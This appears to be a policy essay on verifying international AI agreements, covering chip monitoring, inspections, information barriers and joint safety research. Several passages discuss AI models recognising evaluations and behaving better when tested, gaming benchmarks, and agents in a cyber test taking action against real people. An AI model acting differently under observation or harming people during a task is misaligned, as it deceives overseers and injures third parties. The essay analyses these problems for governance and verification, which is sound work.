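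Satellites can already photograph large data centres, and sales records show where many chips went. This evidence gives a rough idea of how much computing power a country has, but not what it is used for, since the same data centre can train a new model or answer customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model's weights. Inspectors would later examine a random sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run had produced each snapshot. The inspectors could repeat part of that run to check the developer's account.

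A small sample can be enough. Imagine a country with a million registered chips, 10,000 of which (1%) took part in a secret training run. If inspectors examine 300 chips at random, the probability that they pick at least one of the 10,000 is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

But if the 10,000 chips were smuggled and never registered, the probability of detecting them is zero, however many registered chips the inspectors examine. Better training methods may also make a secret run small enough to hide.

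Chip monitoring is also much better at checking some rules than others. It could show that a developer had trained a larger model than an agreement allowed, but almost nothing about whether the developer had run the bioweapons test properly, sealed its test environments or reported an incident. The states with leading developers are least likely to accept the limits on development that chip monitoring checks best.

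### Foreign inspectors and secrecy

Rivals have accepted each other's inspectors before. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside an American one in Utah. They monitored what left through the factory gates, without studying how the missiles worked. This is harder to copy for AI because a model, unlike a missile, can leave a data centre unnoticed over a cable. Inspectors would have to look inside the computers, which contain secret information.

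In 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, partly because inspections could expose companies' confidential information and its own defensive research. AI inspections would raise the same commercial and military concerns, because banks and the army may use the same model. A foreign inspector who can examine that model for dangers may also learn how to attack it.

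Evaluators also hold dangerous knowledge, which attracts attackers. A detailed account of how a model helped novices make a pathogen is partly a set of instructions for making one. METR (2026) disclosed in *Update on Security at METR* that attackers had stolen a key for using public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they reached no sensitive information. An international agency that held test results from every leading developer would be a much more attractive target.

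Arms control offers a partial solution. In the late 1990s, American and Russian experts worked with the IAEA on "information barriers", devices that would measure the plutonium in a sealed container and show only whether it met agreed criteria. An AI version could run one country's secret test questions on another country's secret model and reveal only the score. But each side would have to trust a machine that the other might have tampered with. The nuclear project ended in 2002 without either country using the system for routine inspections.

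### What the tests themselves miss

Even perfect access would not help much if the test measured the wrong thing. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently in real use. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

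For example, if a model shows no misbehaviour in 1,000 test runs, we can be 95% confident that the true rate under the same conditions is below about 3/1,000, or 0.3%. But if the model suspects a test in 960 of those runs and always behaves well when it does, only the other 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. The upper limit on its misbehaviour rate in that situation is about 3/40, or 7.5%. This is the pessimistic case, because a model can suspect a test without changing its behaviour. But it can also have suspicions that it never writes down, so even the 40 runs may not be reliable.

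Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. An AI model could similarly learn to behave better during tests, either by accident or because a dishonest developer trained it to, and a foreign inspector would have trouble telling which had happened. This is less of a problem for tests of dangerous capabilities, because a model could only look harmless by failing at tasks it can do, and testers can retrain it to perform better. A shared bioweapons test is therefore more trustworthy than a shared test for loss of control.

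In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that it is premature to talk of "verifying" safety when the risk is loss of control. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might undermine human control, and companies rarely make standardised claims that an outsider could confirm or refute. A model that does well on a benchmark may just have learned in training to game it. Two governments could agree on such a benchmark, check each other's compliance perfectly and still not know whether either country's models were safe. Cotra wants evidence about risk to be transparent so that others can judge it, which redactions like Anthropic's make difficult.

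Tests can also cause harm. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how agents in one of the institute's own cyber tests used their internet access to take sustained action against real people. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. By October it had restricted internet access, added real-time monitoring and reviewed the design of its tests, and could resume most of its work. A common standard would be unwise to require every member to run these tests itself, since even a well-funded institute can have such an accident. A few secure laboratories could run them for everyone, provided other states could send observers and see the results.

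In a parliamentary answer of 3 December (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026), a British minister promised that the institute would publish details of new international technical standards for discussion before the G20 summit in Miami.

### What rivals can safely work on together

Some of these problems need research that governments could do together, but joint research could also strengthen a rival. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues considered whether joint work would advance dangerous capabilities, reveal sensitive information or give a partner opportunities to do harm. They found that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable areas for cooperation.

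A device that proves what a chip has been doing helps each side check the other without improving either side's models. The two sides can also agree on what an incident report should contain without exchanging any code. Joint tests of hacking ability are riskier, because developers could train their models on the tests.

Rival countries also need to care about the same problems. In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025), Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues compared 44 American and Chinese documents from governments and companies. They found at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy, and strong overlap on telling users how AI systems work. They collected the documents in April 2024, and the American ones included President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked. The overlap is therefore better evidence of what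 experts in the two countries could discuss than of what their current governments would sign.

Models that recognise when they are being tested could be a good subject for such work. At an unofficial meeting in Beijing in 2024, scientists from both countries included deceiving regulators among the "red lines" that AI systems should not cross. Research on detecting this behaviour would probably do little to make models more capable, although a dishonest developer could use it to hide the behaviour better. The two governments could start by having their laboratories run the same detection method on an open-weight model, which both can already download, so neither would have to reveal anything secret.
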